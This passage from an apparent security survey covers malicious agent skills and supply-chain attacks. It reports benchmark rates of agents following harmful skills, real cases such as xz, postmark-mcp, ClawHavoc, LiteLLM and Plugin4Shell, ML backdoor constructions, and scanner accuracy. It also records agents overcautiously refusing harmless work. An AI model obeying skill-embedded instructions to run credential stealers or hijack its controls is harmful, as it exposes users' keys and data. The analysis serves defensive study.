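| Review before publication | mandatory | not required | not required by the major marketplaces |

Plugins largely closed the route through inherited authority, because their code never ran on the user's machine. Li and colleagues also say that plugins fully separated instructions from data, but this seems overstated. The types limited what the model could send to a plugin, but the plugin's reply could still contain an instruction that the model might follow. A provider could also change the code on its server after the review. None of the three formats can prevent a component from returning false information.

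Because of these boundaries, plugin authors needed programming skills, and a plugin couldn't describe a procedure with many steps. Few developers and users adopted plugins, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024. Skills overcame both limitations by using free text, but this removed the separation between instructions and data.

Li and colleagues consider the lack of a binding declaration especially serious because, they argue, neither a user nor an auditing tool can tell whether a skill's isolation is adequate if its author never declares what it needs. An operator can work around the missing declaration for simple components. For example, converting a local PDF requires no network access, so the operator can block the network and check whether conversions still work.

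### How often agents follow a harmful skill

Two benchmarks measure what agents do when an ordinary task involves a harmful skill. Both benchmarks tested models available in spring 2026, so the rates may differ for newer ones.

In *AgentTrap*, Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave agents 91 tasks with a malicious skill and 50 with a harmless one. Every user request was innocent, such as editing a document. Ten of the malicious tasks used skills from the marketplace ClawHub, and the researchers created the rest by adding attacks to popular skills. They ran all the tasks in a controlled environment with fake credentials, and counted an attack as successful only if it left evidence they had specified in advance.

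Each model worked with a basic set of tools, and most also worked inside a full agent program. The table shows how many malicious tasks had each outcome for the models tested in Codex or Claude Code. "Neither" includes tasks where the agent never triggered the attack and tasks with an unclear result.

| Model | Setting | Attack succeeded | Agent blocked it | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | basic tools | 43 | 0 | 48 |
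| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex | 64 | 2 | 25 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | basic tools | 55 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Codex | 54 | 2 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku | basic tools | 27 | 1 | 63 |
| Claude Haiku | Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | basic tools | 17 | 30 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 2 |

With basic tools, 75 attacks succeeded against Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, more than against any other model, and it blocked only 5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model that blocked more attacks than it carried out. With basic tools, it also refused legitimate work in 5 of the 50 harmless tasks.

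A model may have a low number of successful attacks because it encountered few, not because it defended itself. Sonnet 4.6 got further into the skills' workflows in Claude Code than with basic tools, so it encountered more attacks, and both successes and blocks nearly doubled. Among tasks where it either carried out or blocked the attack, the success rate barely changed, from 17 out of 47 (36%) with basic tools to 33 out of 89 (37%) in Claude Code.

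Attacks succeeded most often when they resembled normal setup work, such as changing settings or connecting a new service. This makes the persistence route more worrying, because it relies on this kind of change. The models were better at resisting hidden text and obvious prompt injection.

*OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested 263 risky skills from public marketplaces. Of these, 139 were plainly malicious. The other 124 did things that a user might legitimately authorise but that went beyond the request in the test. The tests covered 15 combinations of a model and a coding agent, using 13 models and three agents (Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI).

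The rate of unsafe actions ranged from 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code to 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI. Agents warned the user about the risk in 20% to 80% of cases. All the agents had instructions to put the user's goals before the skill's and to consider hidden risks, so agents without those instructions might do worse.

Noticing a risk and avoiding it were different abilities. Gemini 3.1 Pro warned the user in 73% of cases but acted unsafely in 27%. In 8% of cases it did both, sometimes because the warning came after the damage. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted unsafely in 21% of cases but warned the user in only 48%, so it often avoided the harmful step without mentioning any danger.

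Averaged over all the combinations, the rate of unsafe actions was 22.0% for the plainly malicious skills and 35.6% for those whose risk depended on what the user had authorised. Agents were worst at noticing skills that tried to take over the agent's controls, warning about them in 19% of cases and acting unsafely in 50%.

Attacks on the same system succeeded more often in AgentTrap than in OpenSkillRisk. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, they succeeded in 36% of the malicious tasks in AgentTrap and 18% in OpenSkillRisk. Against GPT-5.3 Codex in Codex, the rates were 59% and 24%. The extra instruction in OpenSkillRisk may explain part of the gap, but the benchmarks also used different skills and tasks.

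Liu and colleagues then tested a text-based defence, a guard skill that describes common risks, with four models. When the agent could decide whether to open the guard skill, unsafe actions fell by only 1 to 4 percentage points, since an agent that hasn't noticed a risk has little reason to look for advice about it. When the researchers loaded the guard skill in advance, unsafe actions fell by 11 to 21 points, but the agents were overcautious in 22.5% of tests with harmless skills, up from 1.9% when they could choose. The researchers based the guard skill on the benchmark's own risk categories, so it may be less effective against other kinds of attack.

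## Which guarantees failed in real supply-chain compromises?

Benchmarks measure what an agent does with a harmful skill that is already installed. Real attacks also show how harmful components get installed and which safeguards miss them. In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker does harm through a component that its users chose to trust. They may have an origin guarantee, meaning that a particular publisher released the file and nobody has altered it since. But they usually want a behaviour guarantee, meaning that the file does its job and nothing harmful.

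### xz: a backdoor from a trusted maintainer

The 2024 attack on xz, a compression library found on many Linux systems, involved no AI agents. Lasse Collin, the library's author, maintained it as an unpaid hobby. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending harmless patches in October 2021. Other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over control. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the project's code directly, and Jia Tan's first release followed in March 2023. Linux distributions, which package software for their users, relied on the project's maintainers and their signed releases.

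In February 2024, Jia Tan added a backdoor to xz in two parts. One part was hidden in the repository, inside compressed test files that nobody was likely to examine. The other was an altered build script that unpacked the hidden code and inserted it into the liblzma library. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that this script was only in the release archives that distributions download. Tukaani (2024), the xz project's own site, confirms that the script was never in the repository and that the test files are harmless without it. A reviewer could therefore have read all the source code in the repository and assessed it correctly, while the distributions were building a different program.

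The backdoored releases of XZ Utils, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, mostly reached systems that were still in testing. Debian's *DSA-5649-1* lists the testing, unstable and experimental distributions as affected, but no stable version. Fedora shipped the backdoor in its development version and a beta. The US cybersecurity agency CISA advised users to return to an earlier release (*Reported Supply Chain Compromise Affecting XZ Utils Data Compression Library, CVE-2024-3094*, 2024).

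Andres Freund found the backdoor because logins through SSH, the usual program for controlling a server remotely, were using too much processor time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March 2024, 34 days after the first malicious release.

Tukaani states that Jia Tan created and signed the malicious XZ Utils archives, so a signature check would have correctly confirmed who signed them. The backdoor broke the guarantee that only authorised people can run commands on a server, because it let the attacker run them without logging in.

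Even that guarantee failed only on some systems. SSH doesn't use xz itself, but Debian, Fedora and several other distributions modified it to load a system library that in turn loaded xz. Arch Linux and NixOS didn't, so xz was outside their trusted computing base for remote logins, and the malicious library couldn't affect those logins. A developer had proposed removing xz from the system library as part of a general effort to reduce dependencies. The library's maintainers accepted the change on 5 March, and it would apparently have defeated the attack once distributions adopted it.

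### postmark-mcp: a hidden recipient on every mail

The MCP server postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial service. Users could install it from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. Its name suggested that Postmark had made it, but Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had not yet published its own server on npm. Koi, a firm that sells protection against malicious packages, reports that the publisher had copied the code of Postmark's genuine server from GitHub, so the tool worked as users expected.

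Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the publisher controlled. Postmark says the publisher had used 15 earlier versions to build trust. This may have taken only two days. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September 2025 and the malicious version to 17 September. Koi warns that a tool can also be legitimate for months before it turns malicious.

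Koi's estimate of the damage is, by its own account, a guess. It starts with 1,500 downloads a week, assumes that 20% of them are in active use, and counts each as a separate organisation. If each organisation sends 10 to 50 mails a day, the publisher received between

$$1{,}500 \times 0.2 \times 10 = 3{,}000 \quad\text{and}\quad 1{,}500 \times 0.2 \times 50 = 15{,}000$$

mails a day. Only the number of downloads is a measurement. If ThaiCERT's dates are right, it also covers little more than a week, because OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, listed the package as malicious on 26 September.

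Koi found the attack when its software flagged a change in the package's behaviour. The publisher then deleted the package from npm, but this didn't remove copies people had already installed.

Postmark's own service remained secure, and npm seems to have delivered exactly what the publisher uploaded. The behaviour guarantee failed, and the mail agent's P1 would have failed with it. Asking the user to approve each mail before the agent's program passed it to the server wouldn't have helped, because the server would have added the second recipient after the user approved a mail to Anna. A firewall that allowed connections only to Postmark wouldn't have helped either, because the hidden copy was part of an ordinary request to Postmark. Enforcing P1 would have required a check after the server that read the complete list of recipients.

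A stricter identity check might not have helped either. According to Koi, the publisher was a software engineer who used a real name and had legitimate projects on GitHub. Verifying those details would not have shown npm what was in version 1.0.16.

### ClawHavoc: skills that were malicious from the start

Users of OpenClaw, an agent that runs on their own computers, find most of their skills on the marketplace ClawHub. In early 2026, they could judge a skill there by little more than its name, description, ratings and download count. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al.) reports that anyone with an account more than a week old could publish a skill, and that no marketplace tied its publishers to verified identities. Attackers gave their skills names resembling those of popular skills and inflated their ratings and download counts.

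These skills didn't need an update to become harmful. Koi (2026) describes the usual pattern. A skill for summarising videos, for example, had professional-looking instructions to install a helper program first, and the helper stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found a false prerequisite of this kind in 607 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub (86.3%), and classifies most of the sample as ordinary malware adapted to a new setting.

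Either the agent or the user might follow the instructions. If a user pasted the installation command into a terminal, the agent took no part in the theft, so a monitor that checked all of the agent's tool calls would have had nothing to block.

Two security vendors, Koi and Antiy, have counted the malicious skills, and *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), an academic study, also provides a count. The response team at Antiy, a Chinese company, extended Koi's analysis.

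| Count | Skills examined | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, around 1 February 2026 | 2,857 | 341, including 335 from one campaign |
| Antiy, by 5 February | not stated | at least 1,184 |
| Koi, by 16 February | over 10,700 | 824 |
| *From Instructions to Exploits*, 20 April | 66,157 | 627 |

The malicious share fell from about 12% in Koi's first audit to about 1% in the April study. This was partly because the marketplace had grown so much, but the studies also used different methods. A few publishers were responsible for most of the malicious skills. Antiy traced the 1,184 skills it identified to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. By July, only 23 of the 627 skills in the academic study were still identifiable in ClawHub's records.

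None of these figures measures how many people lost data. *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* (2026), by Snyk, another security vendor, reports 7,743 downloads for one malicious skill. But attackers were inflating download counts on that marketplace, so the number is weak evidence.

Koi discovered the campaign by auditing every skill on ClawHub. Ordinary antivirus software was poorly suited to the task. *From Automation to Infection* (2026), by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, describes a skill that claimed to provide financial data. No antivirus engine flagged the skill, which contained almost no code. But when VirusTotal tested the macOS program that the skill led users to download, 16 engines recognised it as malicious.

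ClawHub gave users almost no guarantee of a skill's origin, because they could see which account had published it but not who owned the account. The behaviour guarantee failed completely for anyone who ran the helper. The stolen data included keys for AI services and for logging in to other computers, so the damage could spread beyond the user's machine. Fixing flaws in OpenClaw's software wouldn't have stopped the campaign, because it didn't depend on any. OpenClaw has since arranged for VirusTotal to scan every published skill daily, but warns users that a clean result doesn't mean a skill is safe.

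### The Zenity clones: harmless until people had installed them

Paperclip is a popular AI tool that comes with its own skills for agents. On 2 July 2026, according to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, an attacker copied the entire project into a GitHub organisation with a nearly identical name. By 5 July, the copied skills were on skills.sh, a public registry run by Vercel. They were still identical to the genuine skills, so anyone inspecting them then would have correctly found them harmless. The rising installation counts, which users could see, also made them look trustworthy.

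On 11 July, the attacker added a malicious installation guide. The skills' main instructions still described legitimate tasks, and an agent would open the guide only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. In the guide, the attacker presented their own copy as the only supported version and instructed the agent to download and run a program that stole passwords and access keys. The registry entry stayed the same, so the malicious skills kept the clean versions' reputation. A month earlier, Air Security had shown that an attacker could change a skill's effect after people had adopted it.

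By early August, the installation counters for these skills added up to more than 1.7 million. Zenity doesn't know how many people the attack harmed, but the number of victims is probably far smaller:

- The counters record installations, and one person or automated system can install the same skill many times.
- The total adds together several skills from one repository. The skills.sh listing showed six of them on 11 July, and individual counters later approached 300,000. If everyone installed all six, 1.7 million would represent about 280,000 installations of the set.
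- Anyone who installed the skills before 11 July received harmless files, at least until the next update.
- A malicious copy stole nothing until something triggered it, such as an agent following the installation guide.

Zenity noticed the skills on 1 August, while running a large batch of skills in an isolated environment to prepare for a conference talk. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* points out that Zenity sells security for agents and used the case to promote a free tool that tests skills in an isolated environment.

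The same attacker had also uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the malicious skills stayed on skills.sh for three weeks.

If a reviewer had checked the skills before 11 July, any guarantee about their behaviour would have covered only the files as they were then. The look-alike organisation published both the clean and the malicious versions, so the skills' origin never changed.

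Even a more elaborate origin check can be misleading, as one of the PyPI packages shows. The project's public source code was harmless, but the attacker had separately uploaded a malicious file by hand. An automated workflow fetched that file and sent it to PyPI through OIDC, a login method that lets PyPI confirm which project's workflow is publishing a package. PyPI could correctly identify the workflow, but the package contained code that wasn't in the public source.

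### LiteLLM: a component that users hadn't chosen

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets programs use models from many companies through a single interface. *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026), by the security vendor NetSPI, puts its downloads at 95 million in the month before the attack, though this isn't a count of users. Many people had LiteLLM without choosing it, because some agent frameworks and MCP servers depend on it. Installing one of them also installs LiteLLM, often the newest version. These users relied on the developers of those tools, who in turn relied on LiteLLM.

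On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirms that both versions contained code for stealing passwords and access keys, and that other software could have installed them as a dependency. One version included a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the malware could run even if no program used LiteLLM.

LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it used while preparing releases, but this explanation is still provisional. Attackers had compromised Trivy earlier and reportedly used stolen credentials to reach LiteLLM's publishing system. *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (Schaumann, 2026), a notice on a public security mailing list, gives the same cause and also treats it as unconfirmed.

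LiteLLM (2026) says in a later update that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. This is hard to reconcile with the timeline from the security vendor Integrity360 (2026), in which they were discovered 69 minutes after the first upload. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package within about five hours of that upload to check their system. The project hasn't said how many victims there were.

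A programming mistake by the attackers helped expose them. Integrity360 reports that the malware accidentally kept starting copies of itself until a machine at the research company FutureSearch crashed. *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how Callum McMahon then used Claude to confirm that the package was malicious and reported it to PyPI.

Even the origin guarantee held only partly here. The attackers seem to have used valid credentials, so PyPI recorded the publishing account accurately, but LiteLLM's developers hadn't released the files. The source code on GitHub remained clean. Users of the project's official Docker image, a ready-made installation package, were safe because the image specified exact versions of its components. Anyone who stayed on version 1.82.6 or earlier was also safe. LiteLLM's developers later checked the previous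 20 versions and found no sign of the malware, and an outside firm reviewed the result.

### What an origin check proves

Suppose a publisher releases a file $f$ and a user receives a file $f'$. If their cryptographic fingerprints match, the user can conclude for all practical purposes that $f' = f$. A valid signature also shows that someone with the publisher's private key approved $f$. But the user wants to know that every run of the file satisfies some property $L$:

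$$\forall t \in \text{Runs}(f'):\;\; t \in L$$

Knowing that $f' = f$ still leaves the question of whether the publisher's copy, $f$, behaves well. The origin check is very useful if someone has already proved that it does, because the proof then applies to every faithful copy. Without such a proof, the check guarantees only that all users have the same unverified file.

The five cases differ in how much a careful origin check would have helped. The table compares it with two other precautions.

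| Case | Checking who published the file | Keeping an earlier version | Comparing the file with the genuine source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| xz | no help: a real maintainer signed it | would have worked | might have worked, but release archives normally contain extra build files |
| postmark-mcp | would have worked if users had asked Postmark | would have worked | would have worked |
| ClawHavoc | could have exposed imitations of known skills | no help: the skills were malicious from the start | could have exposed imitations of known skills |
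| Zenity clones | would have worked if users had noticed the altered name | would have worked with skill files from before 11 July | would have worked |
| LiteLLM | no help if users relied on the PyPI account | would have worked | would have worked |

Origin checks are most useful against impersonation. They can also stop an attacker who has stolen a publisher's password, if the publisher signs each release with a key the attacker doesn't have and users check the signature. LiteLLM started signing its Docker images after it was attacked. Signing would not have stopped Jia Tan, who was authorized to sign xz releases.

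Staying on an earlier version would have helped in four of the five cases, but only because a harmless earlier version existed. Someone who had pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.16 would have kept running the malicious code. Users who never update also miss fixes for ordinary security flaws, so most eventually have to accept a new version and need some reason to trust it.

In all the agent cases, users lost something close to what Qu and colleagues call tool integrity, the requirement that components keep to their documented behaviour. They found that the general-purpose defences they assessed mostly do not cover this property, because those defences are designed on the assumption that tools do what their interfaces specify. The defences check whether the model has chosen the right tool and arguments. An agent that used postmark-mcp could have passed such a check every time, since it called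 the correct tool with the correct recipient, and the tool added the other address afterwards.

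## Can inspection turn an unverified component into a verified one?

An origin check doesn't show whether the publisher's file behaves well, so the obvious next step is to inspect it. Inspection can establish this for a short script that loads nothing else. For many other components it can't, because no method can determine whether they behave well, because they change after the check, or because the inspector makes mistakes.

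### What a checker can decide about a program

Ideally, a checking program would examine each new component and report whether it is harmful. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no such checker can be right about every program. His theorem applies to any property of a program's results that some programs have and others lack. The same reasoning covers actions, such as opening a network connection:

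1. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever open a network connection.
2. Take any program $Q$ that doesn't use the network, and write a converter that runs $Q$ first and opens a connection if $Q$ finishes.
3. The converter opens a connection exactly when $Q$ finishes, so the checker could tell whether any such program finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, so the checker can't exist.

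(Real computers have finite memory, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. But a single kilobyte has $2^{8192}$ possible states, far too many to check one by one.)

Rice's theorem doesn't make any particular program impossible to analyse. A checker that is allowed to return "don't know" can be right every time it returns "safe". An operator who accepts only the programs it marks "safe" will reject some harmless programs but won't accept a harmful one. The language F\* applies this rule to the verified web server's request handlers, rejecting any it can't prove will finish.

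### When the source code is clean but the program isn't

Reviewers usually read source code, but the computer runs what a compiler makes from it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) how an attacker can exploit the difference:

1. Change the compiler so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. Change it again so that, whenever it compiles a compiler, it adds both changes to the result.
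3. Compile this version once, install it, and restore the original source code.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, but the installed compiler adds the changes to every new compiler it builds. Reading the source code will therefore never reveal the attack.

David A. Wheeler described a way to detect it in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). Let $A$ be the suspect compiler, $s$ its source code, and $T$ a second compiler from an independent source. Write $X(s)$ for the program that compiler $X$ produces from $s$. The inspector computes

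$$A_1 = T(s), \qquad A_2 = A_1(s)$$

and compares $A_2$ with $A$. The files $A_1$ and $A$ will differ, because different compilers produced them. But if $A$ is honest, both carry out the instructions in $s$, so they should produce identical output when they compile $s$. If $A_2$ matches $A$ bit for bit, then $A$ really does correspond to its source code, unless $T$ contains a matching alteration. The method requires a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input. Wheeler later applied it to GCC, a widely used C compiler.

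A match doesn't show that the source code is harmless, so someone still has to review it. The equivalent test for a large model's weights would be to repeat the entire training run and get exactly the same numbers. Even then, the inspector would know only that the weights came from the stated data, and an attacker might have poisoned that data.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some altered models are beyond any practical inspection. Suppose a supplier trains a filter $h$ that labels incoming mail "safe" or "unsafe". The supplier then delivers a different filter, $\hat h$, which treats part of each mail as a possible digital signature $\sigma$ of the rest, $m$:

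$$\hat h(m, \sigma) = \begin{cases} \text{safe} & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } m \\ h(m, \sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The supplier can get any mail through the filter by adding a signature made with the secret key. A tester who lacks the key would have to forge a signature to find even one mail on which the two filters differ. The proof therefore assumes that nobody can forge signatures efficiently, an assumption that much of internet security also relies on.

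A tester who can read the filter's code would notice the signature check, so Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction that hides the backdoor even from someone with the complete model and its training data. It applies to a simple kind of network whose training begins with a random choice of numbers. The attacker draws these numbers from a distribution that looks random but has evenly spaced layers in a secret direction, then trains the model normally. Detecting the layers is as hard as solving Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem that cryptographers have linked to hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

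These results don't show that any model in use has such a backdoor, and ordinary backdoors may be much easier to find. The second construction covers only networks far simpler than a language model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis and colleagues, 2024) extends the attack to deep networks and language models. The extension requires a stronger assumption, that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can tell from its code which of several equivalent programs it came from.

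There has also been progress on defence. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed that an operator can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The idea is easiest to see when the correct answers follow a linear function $g$, so that $g(x+r) = g(x) + g(r)$. Instead of asking the model about $x$, which may be a trigger, the operator picks a random $r$ and computes

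$$g(x) = g(x + r) - g(r)$$

from the model's answers to $x+r$ and $r$. If the inputs are whole numbers modulo a prime, each question on its own is completely random, so the attacker can't steer it towards a trigger. A model that is wrong on 1% of random inputs then gives the right result at least 98% of the time for every $x$, including the attacker's triggers. But the operator has to know that the correct answers have this kind of structure, and nobody knows of a comparable formula for summarising contracts.

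Inspecting the training data can also miss a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues (November 2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, studied small models and fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. They found that poisoned data with little effect alone can create a hidden backdoor once someone adds clean, contrasting data. An inspector who trained a test model on only the poisoned data might see nothing wrong, because, as with the greeter and the adviser, checking each part separately can miss what they do together.

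### What changes after the check

Let $f$ be a component's files and $e_t$ everything those files load from elsewhere at time $t$. Even a perfect inspection at time 0 establishes only that the component behaves well with $f$ and $e_0$. If an agent later loads files $f'$, the result still applies if

$$f' = f \quad\text{and}\quad e_t = e_0$$

The security firm AIR, or Air Security, demonstrated a failure of each condition in 2026.

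#### The skill with a changing web page

AIR's June experiment used a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to build a web page using Google's design tool Stitch. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AIR submitted it to a collection of 156 skills with around 36,000 stars on GitHub. The submission was accepted after a few days, so the skill appeared under a popular project's name. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

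In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, the developer Johannes Hoppe (2026) reports finding no malicious line in the skill's file. Its instructions were to treat an online documentation page as authoritative, install the necessary software, and not bother the user with technical details. An honest author might write the same instructions for a new tool that changes often. But the page's address belonged to AIR, not Google.

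At first, the address led to the genuine Stitch documentation. The scanners AIR tested, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, examined only the files in the package, and all rated the skill safe. Once many people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script.

The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else. AIR counted these reports to get its figure of roughly 26,000 agents. This is better evidence than a download counter, because an agent had to run the script to be counted. But the number comes from AIR alone, and The Hacker News points out that the company was launching its own skill marketplace at the time. No one has confirmed AIR's claim that it could have taken full control of every agent.

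A reviewer could have stopped this attack by rejecting any skill that takes instructions from an outside page. But that rule would also exclude harmless skills whose authors keep their installation guides online.

An attacker can also take over the place where a skill is stored. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found seven abandoned GitHub repositories that marketplaces still pointed to and outsiders could take over. This exposed 121 skills, one of which had more than 1,000 recorded installations.

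#### Plugin4Shell

The usual protection against changed files is pinning: recording which version a reviewer approved and loading only that version. Red Hat (2026) warns that, without pinning, anyone who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever its author published last. Git, which stores most of these projects, makes pinning easy because it gives each version an identifier calculated from its contents.

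In September 2026, AIR disclosed that four major coding agents didn't check that they had loaded the pinned version. The agents were Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, describes the main form of the attack:

1. A plugin's author publishes a harmless version, and a marketplace reviews it and records its identifier.
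2. The author creates a branch, a named line of development, and uses that identifier as its name. The branch contains malicious code.
3. The author makes this branch the project's default.
4. The agent asks Git for the recorded identifier, gets the branch with that name, and reports that it has installed the pinned version.

The reviewer may have assessed the plugin correctly, and the marketplace's record is accurate, but the agent runs code other than the reviewed version. To prevent this, the agent only has to calculate the identifier of the code it has loaded and compare it with the recorded one.

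Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace an installed plugin without the user doing anything. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes millions of agents as vulnerable, which doesn't mean they were attacked. A marketplace could block the attack above by accepting only projects from hosts that forbid such branch names, but this wouldn't fix a different version of the flaw in Gemini CLI, so the complete solution had to come from the agents' makers.

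Trent reports that AIR notified the vendors in June. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.179 of Claude Code, and OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 of Codex. Microsoft hadn't released a fix for Copilot when AIR published its findings, and Google retired Gemini CLI instead of repairing it.

### How accurate are the scanners?

The marketplaces' own scanners differ widely in the share of skills they flag as dangerous. Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 skills and report that scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23.0% on skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory. Such large differences suggest that many of the warnings are false.

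To test this, they checked whether flagged skills made sense as part of the projects they came from. A skill that reads passwords looks suspicious alone but may be normal in a password manager. Of 2,887 pairings of a flagged skill with a project, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The others could still be harmful, since an attacker can write or copy a whole project to match a malicious skill, as the attacker behind the Zenity clones did. Holzbauer and colleagues treat the result as a way to decide what to examine first.

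Two studies from early 2026 took skills from the same two marketplaces but counted different things. For *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 31,132 skills and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1%. When checked against human labels, 86.7% of the scanner's warnings were correct, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. But "vulnerability" included careless programming, such as not specifying a software package's version. The researchers thought that patterns in 5.2% of the skills strongly suggested malicious intent.

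Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, looked for skills that actually did something malicious:

1. They searched 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns and flagged 4,287.
2. They ran the flagged skills in isolated environments containing fake passwords and access keys. Of these, 762 did something suspicious.
3. Two researchers reviewed those 762 separately and confirmed 157 as malicious.

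The 157 confirmed skills were 3.7% of those flagged at the start and 0.16% of the whole collection. The 0.16% is about a thirtieth of the 5.2% in the earlier study. One attacker was responsible for more than half of the confirmed skills, and the marketplaces removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

The true number is probably higher. Each test ran for at most 60 seconds, so a skill that waited longer or needed a particular file could appear harmless. In a sample of the flagged skills that the researchers hadn't confirmed, 93.2% contained triggers that hadn't activated during the test. Such triggers aren't necessarily malicious, but the tests couldn't show what they would do. The researchers also didn't run the 94,093 skills that matched no suspicious pattern.

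Another count, Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, found 76 malicious skills among 3,984, or 1.9%. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned 134,934 skills and identified 82 that hid an attack behind a legitimate-looking function. Many of the other skills it flagged were not disguised, and some contained words like "stealer". Some attackers also hide their instructions from human reviewers. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) examines this practice as part of an analysis of 35,878 skills.

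### Why most warnings can be false

Even a fairly accurate scanner will produce mostly false warnings if malicious skills are rare. Suppose 1 skill in 200 is malicious, and a scanner catches 90% of malicious skills but also flags 5% of harmless ones. These three inputs are invented. For 20,000 skills, they give:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 995 | 18,905 | 19,900 |
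| Total | 1,085 | 18,915 | 20,000 |

The share of flagged skills that are malicious is

$$\frac{90}{1{,}085} \approx 8.3\%$$

So about eleven out of twelve warnings are false. The scanner is still useful, because only about 1 in 1,900 cleared skills is malicious, compared with 1 in 200 before the scan. An operator with plenty of alternatives can avoid every flagged skill.

A real scanner may raise many more false alarms. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (2026), Alfred and Bob describe how the company Workloft ran NVIDIA's scanner on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files that Workloft considered harmless. The scanner produced 276 serious warnings. Seven correctly identified practices that were risky but not malicious, and the other 269 were false alarms. Some of the false alarms concerned skills that quoted an attacker's typical phrases to warn the agent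 about them.

Workloft also planted ten malicious skills. Blocking everything with a serious warning would stop nine of them, but also 41 of the 107 harmless items. At these rates, and with the same invented figure of 1 malicious skill in 200, only about 1.2% of blocked skills would be malicious. The sample is small, and Workloft had turned off the scanner's optional language model, which might have changed the results.

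Detection rates also depend on which attacks the tester includes. *MalSkillBench* found that malicious skills collected from ClawHub mostly come from a few large campaigns. A scanner could do well on that collection by recognising the false prerequisites these skills shared, and still miss other kinds of attack.

A determined attacker can also keep changing a skill until it passes. Suppose each new version has an independent 10% chance of getting past the scanner. After 22 versions, the chance that at least one has passed is

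$$1 - 0.9^{22} \approx 90\%$$

If the scanner is open source, as NVIDIA's is, the attacker can test all these versions privately. The Hacker News reports that a few weeks before AIR published its experiment, the security company Trail of Bits got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. Scanners that examine one skill at a time also miss attacks that need several skills.

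### What inspection can achieve

Scanning still stops many attacks, because many attackers reuse known malware or barely hide what they are doing. After the campaigns of early 2026, ClawHub began to scan its skills and block those it identified as malicious. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, then studied the marketplace from February to May and found five malicious skills that the scanners hadn't blocked. ClawHub deleted them after Unit 42 reported them. The scanners may have missed more, and Unit 42's findings don't show how many attacks the scanners stopped.

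Inspection can also make attacks harder, because the attacker has to hide the harmful part or wait until after the review. The extra effort may be small, though. Hoppe notes that, by AIR's own account, its skill took less than an hour to prepare.

An attacker can't defeat a full proof by trying repeatedly if the proof checker accepts only programs that have the required property. For P1, an operator needs to show only that the converter opens no network connections and never writes to the approval log. If the converter's programming language has no functions for using the network or writing files, both facts follow without a detailed study of the code, provided the language itself works correctly.

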